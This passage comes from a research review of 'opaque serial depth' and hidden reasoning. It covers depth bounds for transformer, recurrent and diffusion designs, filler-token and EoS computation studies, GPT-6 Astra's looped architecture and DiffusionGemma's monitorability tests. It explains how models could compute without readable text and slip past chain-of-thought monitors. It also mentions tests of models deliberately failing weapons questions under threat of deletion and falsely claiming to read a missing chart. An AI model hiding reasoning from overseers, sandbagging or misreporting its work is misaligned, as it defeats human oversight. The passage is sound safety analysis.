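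For Gemma 3 1B, a small autoregressive model from Google, the same method gives a depth of 4,490 levels. The model has 22 layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens, which contribute 169 levels per layer, and 4 layers that attend to the entire context of 32,768 tokens, which contribute 181 levels per layer. The input and output stages add 48. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters, but its depth is 11,662, only 2.6 times as large.

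### How depth grows in different architectures

The table shows how the upper bound on depth grows with the number of layers *L*, the width of the vectors *D* and the number of tokens *T*. The last column evaluates each formula for 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens, but leaves out constant factors, so only the ratios between its values are meaningful.

| Architecture | Opaque serial depth | Example |
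|---|---|---|
| autoregressive transformer | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1,740 |
| recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| continuous thought, *K* unreadable thoughts | *LK*(log *T* + log *D*) | 1.7 million for *K* = 1,000 |
| text diffusion with readable drafts | same as a single pass | 1,740 |
| memory of unreadable vectors kept between conversations | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* | none |

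Unlike a transformer, a recurrent network can pass information from token to token without moving it up a layer, because it updates a stored vector at each token. A path through the network can therefore take up to *L* steps up through the layers and *T* steps across the tokens. Continuous thoughts also let information return from the top layer to the bottom, so each thought allows *L* more layers of computation.

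The number for recurrent networks is far too high for some of them. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) points out that Mamba, a widely used recurrent design, has an equivalent parallel form. Two consecutive Mamba updates can be combined into a single update of the same kind, so a circuit can merge them in pairs, as with the rearrangements of the cups. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the depth. A model can therefore be almost as shallow as a transformer even if it appears to process its input one token at a time.

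Brown-Cohen and colleagues give diffusion the same depth as a single pass only because they treat every draft as readable. They argue that standard training scores each denoising step on its own, so each step learns to write ordinary language. If training instead ran many steps and rewarded only the final text, the drafts could become useful to later steps but unclear to people. Reinforcement learning on complete answers, which researchers already use on LLaDA, creates some pressure in this direction.

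### DiffusionGemma, with and without readable states

DiffusionGemma passes both tokens and vectors between steps, so it does not fit neatly into the table. At each of its 256 positions, it averages the embeddings (input vectors) of all the tokens in its vocabulary, weighted by the probability it assigns to each token. A small network transforms the average, and the next denoising step adds the result to the embedding of the token in the draft.

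Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on depth for a context of about 256,000 tokens, once treating the states between steps as readable and once treating them as unreadable. They compared the results with Gemma 4 26B, the autoregressive model whose architecture DiffusionGemma adapts. The paper does not give the values for 12 and 16 steps. Those rows are calculated from its two published numbers, assuming that depth grows by the same amount with every step, which gives 12,435 per step plus a fixed 11,136.

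| Model | Denoising steps between readable states | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | not applicable | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states readable | 1 | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable | 12 | about 160,000 | 7.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable | 16 | about 210,000 | 9.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, states unreadable | 48 | 608,016 | 28.6 |

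DiffusionGemma can take up to 48 steps, but it normally stops after 12 to 16, once its predictions are confident and no longer change. Engels and colleagues therefore estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the maximum. The maximum still matters for a safety assessment, because a difficult or unusual problem could keep the model going for longer.

The chain of unreadable vectors also ends with each block, because DiffusionGemma starts the next one with empty vectors. Gemma 4 would run 256 passes to write a block's worth of text, so DiffusionGemma actually does less serial computation per block, at most 48 passes. But all the tokens Gemma 4 writes along the way stay in the text, whereas DiffusionGemma's intermediate states disappear. (Engels and colleagues also tested whether people can translate these states into tokens, which would justify the lower number.)

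The ratios are less precise than they look. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. For efficiency, its code sorts the tokens by subnetwork and then restores their order. Engels and colleagues explain that the software they used counts this sorting toward depth, although it adds nothing to the true depth. This probably helps explain why Gemma 4 26B has a measured depth of 21,235, while the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no such subnetworks, has only 13,750. DiffusionGemma has the same kind of subnetworks, so excluding the sorting would reduce the measured depths on both sides of the comparison, perhaps by different proportions.

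Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the same software to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than standard ones. Their example mixture-of-experts model has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But it also has 28 layers instead of 48 and narrower vectors, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the subnetworks.

### Redwood Research's NLS depth

Opaque serial depth leaves it to the user to decide which states are readable. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replace this choice with fixed rules and call the result NLS depth. A state counts as readable only if it meets all of these conditions:

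1. The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
2. It consists only of tokens whose meaning comes from that training, apart from special markers with a known purpose.
3. Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, for example as an encoding of its internal vectors.
4. Training has not adjusted the model by passing gradients back through the tokens from later computation.

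Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't violate these rules, even if it makes the chain of thought garbled or misleading. Sheffield and colleagues accept this so that a company can calculate the depth before training a model, while the design is still easy to change. NLS depth therefore measures the longest computation the model could run without producing any text, not whether a particular chain of thought is understandable.

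They also allow more powerful gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have up to 10²⁶ gates. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a context of *S* tokens, this gives roughly

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

The logarithms come from the large sums in each layer. Three of these sums run over the *d* entries of a vector, and one runs over a wider vector, usually with 4*d* entries, inside the layer's second half. Attention adds up one term per token of context, which gives log₂ *S*. The 17 covers the extra factor of four in the wider vector, a sum of about 128 terms inside each attention head, and some smaller operations.

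With 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives

$$60 \times (4 \times 12 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 82 = 4{,}920$$

Doubling the context adds only 60 to this depth, and doubling the width adds 240. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. If the same network ran 1,000 continuous thoughts instead of writing tokens, its depth would be about 4.9 million.

The choice of gates has a large effect on the calculated depth. For Gemma 3 1B, Sheffield and colleagues get 1,954, less than half of the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated. The network and readable tokens are the same, but the more powerful gates can do several operations at once, and the new circuit also runs some operations in parallel. Depths from different methods therefore should not be compared. Most of the levels just add up numbers, so even within one method, a depth of 4,920 does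 not mean 4,920 steps of reasoning.

By this measure, no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will rise by about 22% a year. Switching to continuous thoughts could increase depth a thousandfold at once.

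### Where the two measures disagree

Both groups treat plain masked diffusion as shallow. LLaDA and Dream pass only tokens and blanks between steps, and the tokens get their meaning from ordinary text. But Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma among the substantially deeper designs, because its extra vectors are not tokens. The table compares how the two papers classify several kinds of intermediate state.

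| Intermediate state | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| chain of thought after reinforcement learning | readable in current models, less certain with much more training | readable |
| tokens in masked diffusion | readable | readable |
| weighted mixtures of tokens | readable if training is unchanged | not readable |
| continuous thoughts | depends on training | not readable |
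| DiffusionGemma's vectors | not classified | not readable |

The clearest disagreement is about weighted mixtures of tokens, which arise when an autoregressive model passes on its whole probability distribution instead of choosing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider such a mixture readable because it consists of tokens and their probabilities, and the model's training has not changed. Sheffield and colleagues do not, because the model's training text contained no such mixtures. For a chain of 1,000 mixtures, the computation between readable states is one pass deep on the first view and 1,000 passes deep on the second.

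DiffusionGemma's vectors also start as weighted mixtures, which is a reason to treat them as readable. But developers trained this model to use them, so the argument based on unchanged training does not apply. The paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues also appeared before the model's release. NLS depth is one version of opaque serial depth, so the two measures do not contradict each other on DiffusionGemma. They give different results only if someone using opaque serial depth decides that the vectors are readable, which changes the upper bound by a factor of about 26.

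A draft can also count as readable without showing the reasoning behind it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a diffusion model that writes "The answer is 8" in one draft and "The answer is 7" in the next. A reader can tell that the model changed its answer, but not why. In a chain of thought, the reason would more often be in the text, because the model imitates the way people write out their reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues likewise suspect that diffusion drafts will be much harder to follow than a chain of thought. They considered a stricter rule under which a state would count as readable only if the model writes few tokens per pass, such as a sentence rather than 10,000 tokens. They left this rule out of their main definition because they don't expect it to matter much at present, though it would matter a great deal for large diffusion models.

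### Depth available and depth used

A low upper bound is more informative than a high one. No training method can make a network run a longer unreadable chain than the bound allows, so a low bound supports the argument that long plans must appear in text. A high bound doesn't support that argument, but it also isn't evidence that the model does any long reasoning in its vectors.

A high NLS depth sometimes comes from an operation that could not hide any reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers twice runs a repetitive procedure for rescaling a small table of 16 numbers. Each run adds 100 levels, for a total of 12,200. The procedure has no learned weights and does very little arithmetic, and Sheffield and colleagues consider the high depth a flaw in their measure. They consider the increased depth of another Chinese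 model, Kimi-K3, a real but moderate concern because it comes from recurrent layers that the model learns to use.

Depth also leaves out the amount of work done in parallel. A model could use padding or a long context to compare thousands of possible plans at once, and its depth would hardly change. Many agents exchanging unreadable vectors could also do far more hidden work than a single agent of similar depth. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest a second measure, the total computation done by models connected without readable text between them.

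Trained networks may use only a small part of their depth, as Li and colleagues' twelve-layer transformers apparently did when they failed to combine six permutations. A diffusion model with 48 steps could do the same. If most of those steps only make small corrections to the wording, the model has a high opaque depth but does little hidden reasoning.

Outsiders often cannot calculate even the available depth, because the leading companies keep their architectures secret. OpenAI has said only that the depth of its recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to disclose the depths of their most capable general-purpose models, including internal prototypes. Companies would report each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated the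 same way, so that the choice of gates matters less. Outside evaluators could check the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture. Because depth alone does not show what a model can do with it, the proposal also suggests measuring how well models solve problems without writing a chain of thought, and whether a new design improves this ability faster than overall performance.

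## Measurements of reasoning that is not written down

Several frontier models can solve competition math problems without writing any intermediate steps, and some do better when meaningless text follows the problem. Researchers measure this ability by making a model answer immediately and varying the problem or the text around it. These tests give some idea of how much a trained network can do within the depth of its architecture.

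### Filler tokens in autoregressive models

Filler tokens are padding that looks like text, such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. Researchers showed in 2024 that transformers could use dots to match the accuracy of a chain of thought on certain tasks, but only after special training. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a small study at Redwood Research, tested filler such as "a b c d e" before the answer and found no benefit for three commercial models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

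*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) found that newer models do benefit from both. Each prompt contains ten solved examples with bare answers, then a new problem, then the numbers from 1 up to some limit as filler. The model must reply with only a number. In another version, the prompt repeats the problem several times instead of including the filler numbers. The table gives accuracy on computer-generated arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers.

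| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 | Problem given 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.5% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
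| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

The differences in the last four rows and GPT-5.2's gain from counting are small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro is unusual because its score fell 21 points with counting and rose 15 with repetition.

Greenblatt also tested Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy problems from school math competitions. It solved 45% of them with no filler and 51% after counting to 300. Replacing the numbers with dots gave 50%, and 300 words of nonsense Latin gave 51%, so the content of the filler hardly matters. The length of the filler does affect the score, but longer filler isn't always better. On the arithmetic problems, Opus 4.5 scored lower after counting to 1,000 than after counting to 100.

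Filler probably helps because each position in an autoregressive model receives information only from earlier positions, so only the positions after the problem have access to all of it. Without filler there are very few of those. A second copy of the problem also adds such positions. The theorems about padding imply that the additional positions give the network more width but no more depth. The extra width can still be useful here, because the expressions have at most seven operations and a frontier model has dozens of layers. The network could, for example, work out different parts of an expression at different positions. Greenblatt's results don't show whether filler helps with anything besides arithmetic, since even the word problems involve some.

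*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models compute at these positions. It tests two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on retrieving facts, combining numbers in parallel and manipulating strings. Attention carries information from the question to the filler, and from the filler to the answer. Replacing the stored vectors at the filler positions with those from another example changed the model's answer to that example's answer. But DeepSeek V3 gained nothing measurable from filler on Greenblatt's arithmetic, so whether a model can use the extra positions seems to depend a lot on the task.

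### How long a task models can do without writing

Without a chain of thought, many models fail on calculations that their depth should easily allow. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) had models look up values and report their sum, and recorded the largest number of values each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. When they had to answer directly, none of Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 got beyond six. Adding six numbers in pairs takes only three rounds, so these models were not running out of layers. They could handle much longer sums with a chain of thought.

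For harder and more varied tasks, researchers use a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model gets right 50% of the time. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) applies this measure to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using 37 benchmarks that range from math and science to puzzles and code. Astra was instructed to give its answer as the first token, without planning or checking, and it produced no reasoning tokens in any run.

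Astra did so well that the tests could not give a precise estimate. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the set has few long tasks on which it might fail. The researchers therefore tried adding imaginary benchmarks with longer tasks and assumed that Astra would get every question wrong. The table shows how strongly the result for the 31 short-answer benchmarks depends on such choices. (The last row is the median of repeated fits to resampled data, and the others are single fits.)

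| Data used | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| all short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours | 13 minutes to far beyond the longest tasks |
| without the benchmarks Astra has nearly solved | 9 minutes | not given |
| with ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours | 19 minutes | 8 minutes to 1 hour |
| with three imaginary benchmarks of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |

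The researchers settle on 8 minutes to an hour, and consider 15 to 40 minutes most likely. It seems reasonable to assume that Astra would fail every task of many hours, since it does badly on some puzzles that take people only a few minutes. However, the number of imaginary benchmarks is arbitrary.

A single horizon also hides how gradually Astra's success declines. With the ten imaginary benchmarks, the fitted probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is roughly

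$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/19)^{0.55}}$$

The curve gives 50% for tasks of 19 minutes, but 80% only for tasks of about a minute and a half. It fits long tasks poorly, giving about 26% at two hours, although the researchers had entered zero for tasks of that length.

Results also vary widely between benchmarks. Astra made no errors on chains of up to ten lookups, where each result determines the next place to look. It solved 77% of a set of competition math problems, but 31% of the Sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which combine a Sudoku-like grid with arithmetic. Counting to 500 before the answer raised its score on the competition problems by 12 points, but ten filler tokens lowered its score on a benchmark of numerical strategy questions by 14 points.

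### End-of-sequence tokens in diffusion models

Masked diffusion models produce a kind of filler on their own. If the output has 80 positions and the answer needs ten, the model fills the rest with end-of-sequence (EoS) tokens, which mark the end of the text. Attention runs in both directions, so the answer can depend on the vectors at these later positions. *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS* (Breckner and Schuster, 2026) tested whether models use these positions for computation.

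One study tested LLaDA-1.5, Dream and LLaDA2.0-mini on three tasks: adding and subtracting two to six numbers, tracking objects that move between seven boxes, and solving 4×4 Sudokus. The prompts asked for an immediate answer. Increasing the output from 20 to 80 positions generally improved accuracy up to a point, although the shortest output already had room for the answer and the models wrote no more actual content. On the box task, every eight extra positions let LLaDA-1.5 follow about two more operations. But the number of denoising steps was always half the output length, so the extra steps, rather than the extra positions, could have caused the improvement.

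A second experiment ruled out this explanation by fixing both the number of blanks and the number of steps, then placing between 1 and 128 EoS tokens after the blanks. On the box task, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream improved sharply with two EoS tokens instead of one, and only slightly after that. On Sudoku they did best with 128, with gains of 10% for LLaDA-1.5 and 3% for Dream. LLaDA2.0 hardly benefited, and its output broke down with 64 or more EoS tokens. Its developers trained it to generate in blocks that cannot attend to later blocks, which probably explains why it never learned to use the tokens after its answer.

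The sudden jump from one EoS token to two is a little suspicious, because a scratchpad should become more useful gradually as it grows. Two EoS tokens could instead help because they look more like the padded answers from training. The format also matters in other ways. With two EoS tokens and few blanks, LLaDA-1.5 did slightly better on the box task than with 80 open positions, because it had less room to list too many objects, its most common mistake.

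The strongest evidence comes from an intervention inside the network. Breckner and Schuster ran LLaDA-1.5 and Dream on pairs of related problems, such as the same story with questions about two different boxes, or the same calculation with plus and minus swapped. They then copied the vectors at 16 EoS positions in a single layer from one run into the other. LLaDA-1.5 most often gave the answer to the problem the vectors came from. Most of Dream's arithmetic answers matched neither problem, but more of them matched the source problem than the one in the prompt. If the EoS tokens were only padding, copying their vectors should have had no systematic effect.

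The intervention changed only the vectors, so neither the number of steps nor the format can explain this result. But the result does not establish what the vectors contain. They might hold partial results, but the effect on the output would be similar if they held a copy of the question or a finished answer. To distinguish these cases, researchers could look for particular partial sums in the vectors, or replace one partial sum and check whether the final answer changes by the corresponding amount.

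EoS tokens add width to the computation but not depth, like filler tokens in an autoregressive model. An EoS token that stays in place carries no partial results to the next step, so the network must recompute the vectors at those positions in every pass.

Breckner and Schuster also gave the models up to 1,504 positions for a written chain of thought. With that room, two autoregressive models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, beat the diffusion models on arithmetic and the box task, though LLaDA2.0 came close. LLaDA-1.5 and Dream mostly did better with EoS tokens than with a chain of thought. Since none of the tasks is very hard, this may reflect their poor use of a chain of thought more than the power of the hidden computation. But an overseer is less likely to notice EoS tokens than a row of dots, because EoS tokens look like the normal end of a short answer.

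### GPT-6 Astra's architecture and its chain of thought

In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, writes that the loop repeats part of the network and produces no readable text between repetitions. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI monitors, contrary to Kahn's statement that such a model's only natural-language output is its final answer.

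*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes in full a response from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The essay's guess is that Astra uses three or four loops. It argues that 32 layers run twice should be no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once, so the total depth matters more than the looping. But a developer can increase the number of loops much more easily than the number of layers, perhaps even after training. Pachocki's statement covers only current models, so it doesn't rule out a later increase in loops.

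OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes most of the decline in monitorability to shorter and less informative chains of thought, and says that Astra seems to have less tendency and less need to put its reasoning into words. When Astra writes a long chain, monitorability mostly recovers, but it stays lower on a few tasks. Monitors that read only Astra's actions did better than they had with Sol, but monitors that read everything generally did worse.

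These findings don't show that looping caused the decline. OpenAI did not compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, and Pachocki expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. The limit of a factor of two doesn't rule out looping either, because two models could still differ fourfold in depth if one had half of GPT-4's depth and the other had twice as much.

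An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025), found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. One of AISI's tests measures how hard a math problem models can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved problems that take a student who is strong at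 competition math about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models. Both numbers are estimates of difficulty, but errors in the estimates alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

### Why hard tasks may not need text

The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of consecutive steps it needs. A student may spend 40 minutes on a problem because most of the approaches they try lead nowhere, even though the solution has perhaps a dozen steps. A network can run several approaches in parallel, which takes width but little depth, and its weights may already store a result that the student has to derive. Astra's depth may therefore be enough for many problems that people find hard, even if it is close to GPT-4's.

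This weakens the argument by Korbak and colleagues that serious misbehaviour would have to show up in the chain of thought, because the architecture alone does not reveal which plans a model cannot work out in one pass. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who asked specialists in circuit complexity about such limits. They agreed that a limit on depth is not much use unless it is very low, and Irving considers a depth in the hundreds too high.

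Astra's limited reliability still gives overseers some protection. If a plan had three parts that each took a person 19 minutes, and Astra succeeded at each independently half the time, it would get all three right only one time in eight. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text, which suggests that overseers can still read its reasoning on tasks it can't do without writing. Neither point is very reassuring about short tasks, and the range of tasks that count as short is growing.

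When a model's reasoning is not written down, monitors might read the network's vectors instead. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested this by giving models hints, such as a leaked answer or a user's stated belief. It then checked whether monitors could detect when a model had relied on a hint without admitting it. Some models wrote an ordinary chain of thought, and others used a small number of vectors in its place. On math and question answering, the monitors' success depended more on the task and on their access to the network's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. However, relying on a hint is a simple behaviour, and a plan with many steps could be much harder to recover from a few vectors.

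## Inspecting a released diffusion model

DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is about the same as that of its autoregressive counterpart, Gemma 4 26B, if people can read the vectors it passes between denoising steps, and almost 29 times as high if they can't. Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model's developer, tested whether they can in June 2026. They found that a few ordinary tokens can replace each vector without lowering benchmark scores, and that monitors do about as well on DiffusionGemma's finished text as on Gemma 4's. However, the finished text can be misleading about the order in which the model worked, and it sometimes leaves out a step the model needed.

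### The canvas and the vectors

DiffusionGemma generates text in blocks of 256 tokens, which its developers call canvases. At each denoising step, the sampler draws a candidate token for every position. According to Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it then accepts positions in order of increasing entropy until their entropies add up to about 0.1, and fills the rest with new random tokens. If the model is split 99% to 1% between two tokens at every position, the sampler accepts only two positions. If the split is 99.99% to 0.01%, it accepts 98. The selection starts from scratch at each step, so an accepted position can later go back to noise.

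The canvas therefore reveals little about positions where the model is undecided. If the model is choosing between "eight" and "nine", the canvas may contain "cup" at that position. Both options are still represented in the self-conditioning vector, the weighted average of token embeddings that goes to the next step along with the canvas. If "eight" has a probability of 60% and "nine" 40%, the vector lies between their embeddings, so the next step can take both into account even though neither is on the canvas.

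Denoising normally ends well before the limit of 48 steps, once the average entropy has fallen to 0.005 and the most likely tokens are the same in two consecutive steps. The model then runs a separate pass to add the finished tokens to its context. Only this text passes from one canvas to the next.

### Replacing the vectors with a few tokens

Each self-conditioning vector consists of about 2,800 numbers, so it could in principle hold much more than a list of likely words. To find out how much of this information the model needs, Engels and colleagues rebuilt the vectors from shortened lists at every position and every step. One version kept only the eight most probable tokens, and another kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. The researchers left the kept tokens' probabilities unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. On benchmarks of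 programming, competition math and graduate-level science, the model scored as well with either version as it did with intact vectors. Shorter lists generally lowered the scores.

This is good evidence that, at least on these benchmarks, the model doesn't rely on a hidden code in the discarded part of the vectors. It is weaker evidence that people can read everything that matters, because the shortened vectors still contain exact probabilities, and eight tokens with precise weights can carry more information than the tokens alone. The scores are also averages, so the shortened vectors could still fail on particular problems.

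The researchers then checked what the tokens were, using 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They let the model write up to four canvases per prompt and run all 48 steps on each. A token counted as explained if it matched a token within ten positions of it in the final text, or if its embedding was among the 50 closest to one of those tokens. With the 3% rule, more than 85% of the tokens counted as explained even at the earliest steps. The vectors seem to be mostly guesses about the wording of the finished text.

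With the eight-token rule, many tokens remained unexplained, particularly late in denoising. By then the model is often almost certain of one token, and the other seven have tiny probabilities. Engels and colleagues could not rule out that these unlikely tokens carry hidden reasoning. But scores didn't fall when the 3% rule removed them, so the model did not need them on the benchmarks.

The definition of "explained" is fairly generous. With up to 21 final tokens and 50 neighbours for each, about 1,000 tokens can count as explained, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. A rare word would seldom qualify by accident, but a comma or "the" would qualify almost anywhere in English text. Some of the unexplained tokens may also be harmless, such as words from an alternative phrasing that didn't make it into the final text.

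A follow-up study in August 2026 examined why shorter lists lower the scores. With only the most likely token left at each position, the model often got stuck repeating a token and never reached an answer. With a more cautious sampler (96 steps instead of 48, higher temperatures, and an entropy limit of 0.02 instead of 0.1), most of the loops disappeared, and the model kept most of its accuracy even with a single token per position.

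The loss therefore came largely from the sampler rather than from missing information. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* supports this explanation, because an earlier version of the model fell into similar loops at 48 steps with its vectors intact. However, the new test changed both the vectors and the number of steps. It shows that the model can work without the less likely tokens when given more steps, but those tokens may still help it finish within 48.

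The follow-up study also found a task on which the network computes with the less likely tokens. When asked to pick a letter and then write the letter three places later in the alphabet, DiffusionGemma usually writes "G, J". The researchers raised the probability of H in the vector for the first letter but kept G the most likely. One step later, the second letter changed from J to K, which is three places after H. When they raised several letters at once, the probabilities of all the matching answers rose together more often than chance would explain, so the network can process several candidates in parallel. The same method had no significant effect with multiplication or absolute values. Because the researchers added the extra candidates themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often the network computes this way on its own.

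### Monitoring the finished text

A monitor usually has only the model's written reasoning and answer. Engels and colleagues therefore ran DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 through the public tests from Guan and colleagues' study of monitorability. In one kind of test, the researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, check whether it changes the model's answers, and ask a monitor to detect its influence in the text. In another, every correct solution must use one of a few known theorems, and the monitor must find one of them in the reasoning. The score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. The two models had similar scores.

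The comparison uses only six of the twelve public datasets. On five of the excluded datasets, at least one of the models hardly reacted to the change in its prompt, and on the other, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The excluded datasets include those closest to actual misconduct, which test whether a model claims to have read a missing chart and whether it deliberately fails questions about dangerous weapons when threatened with deletion. The remaining datasets are mostly about hints and theorems. The result is reassuring for those, but it might not extend to deliberate concealment.

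DiffusionGemma also wrote shorter chains of thought than Gemma 4 on every test. Longer chains are generally easier to monitor, so this difference should have lowered DiffusionGemma's scores. Engels and colleagues could not correct for it because developers cannot set the length in either model. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* attributes the short chains to the last stage of training, which used reinforcement learning both to improve answers and to reduce the number of denoising steps. Responses became almost half as long during that stage.

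The technical report also includes results for DiffusionGemma with ordinary left-to-right decoding, which the model can still do. The last column is an average over seven benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma, diffusion | 69.1% | 73.2% | 69.1% | 4,001 |
| DiffusionGemma, left to right | 84.2% | 79.8% | 71.4% | 5,184 |
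| Gemma 4 26B | 88.3% | 82.3% | 77.1% | 7,207 |

DiffusionGemma scores 19 points lower than Gemma 4 on AIME, a math competition, but recovers 15 of those points when it decodes left to right. Most of the loss therefore comes from how the model decodes, not from damage to its weights. Monitorability tests could also compare DiffusionGemma's diffusion and left-to-right modes, which would separate the effect of diffusion from that of the extra training. Comparing DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 mixes the two effects.

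Another complication is that DiffusionGemma generates its canvases from left to right. A response of 4,001 tokens takes about 16 canvases, and each can build only on the finished text of earlier ones. On long problems, the model therefore reasons much like an autoregressive model that writes 256 tokens at a time. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning within a single canvas could be considerably harder to monitor, and suggest testing it on problems that need fewer than 256 tokens.

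### Answers that change as the reasoning appears

Engels and colleagues distinguish variable transparency (being able to read each intermediate state) from algorithmic transparency (knowing how the model got from one state to the next). Each token in a chain of thought can depend only on earlier ones, which narrows down the possible explanations, whereas any token on a diffusion model's canvas can influence any other at the next step. In their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), they conclude that DiffusionGemma is still less algorithmically transparent than autoregressive models.

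In one case study, the model has to count the square numbers between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning in the output. By step 4, its most likely answer was 9, which would be right only if 400 counted. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of the two endpoints, and changed the answer to 8 with much higher confidence.

The model first favoured 9, then corrected the answer after working through the reasoning. A reader can't tell this from the finished text, where the answer comes first and the reasoning looks like a justification written afterwards.

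The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* compares the two models on a similar request, to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and give the answer first. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, got −25, and had to add a correction. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to −15 and then −25, finishing in five steps with only the correct answer in its text. This is better for a user who wants a clean answer, but it removes a useful sign, for anyone monitoring the output, that the problem was difficult for the model.

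The correction doesn't always happen. Engels and colleagues saw the model settle on a wrong answer before finishing its reasoning, and then have trouble changing the text around that answer. This was common when the right answer had a different number of tokens from the wrong one, because all the following text would have had to move.

The model also writes code out of order. When the researchers asked for a Python function, it first wrote the outline, with the function's name, then the main loop, and then the variables and comments above the loop. A reviewer might mistake such a comment for the plan that the code follows, although the model wrote it to fit code already there.

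In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) recorded when DiffusionGemma's sampler first accepted each token in 600 responses. They then correlated this order with the order of the text, where 1 means strict left-to-right writing and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for math, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and about 0 for JSON, a rigid data format. On math, it rose to 0.91 when they compared stretches of 64 tokens instead of single tokens, so the model moves through a math solution roughly from left to right but jumps around within each stretch. On most kinds of task, it accepted between 13 and 26 tokens at a time.

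### Several candidate texts at once

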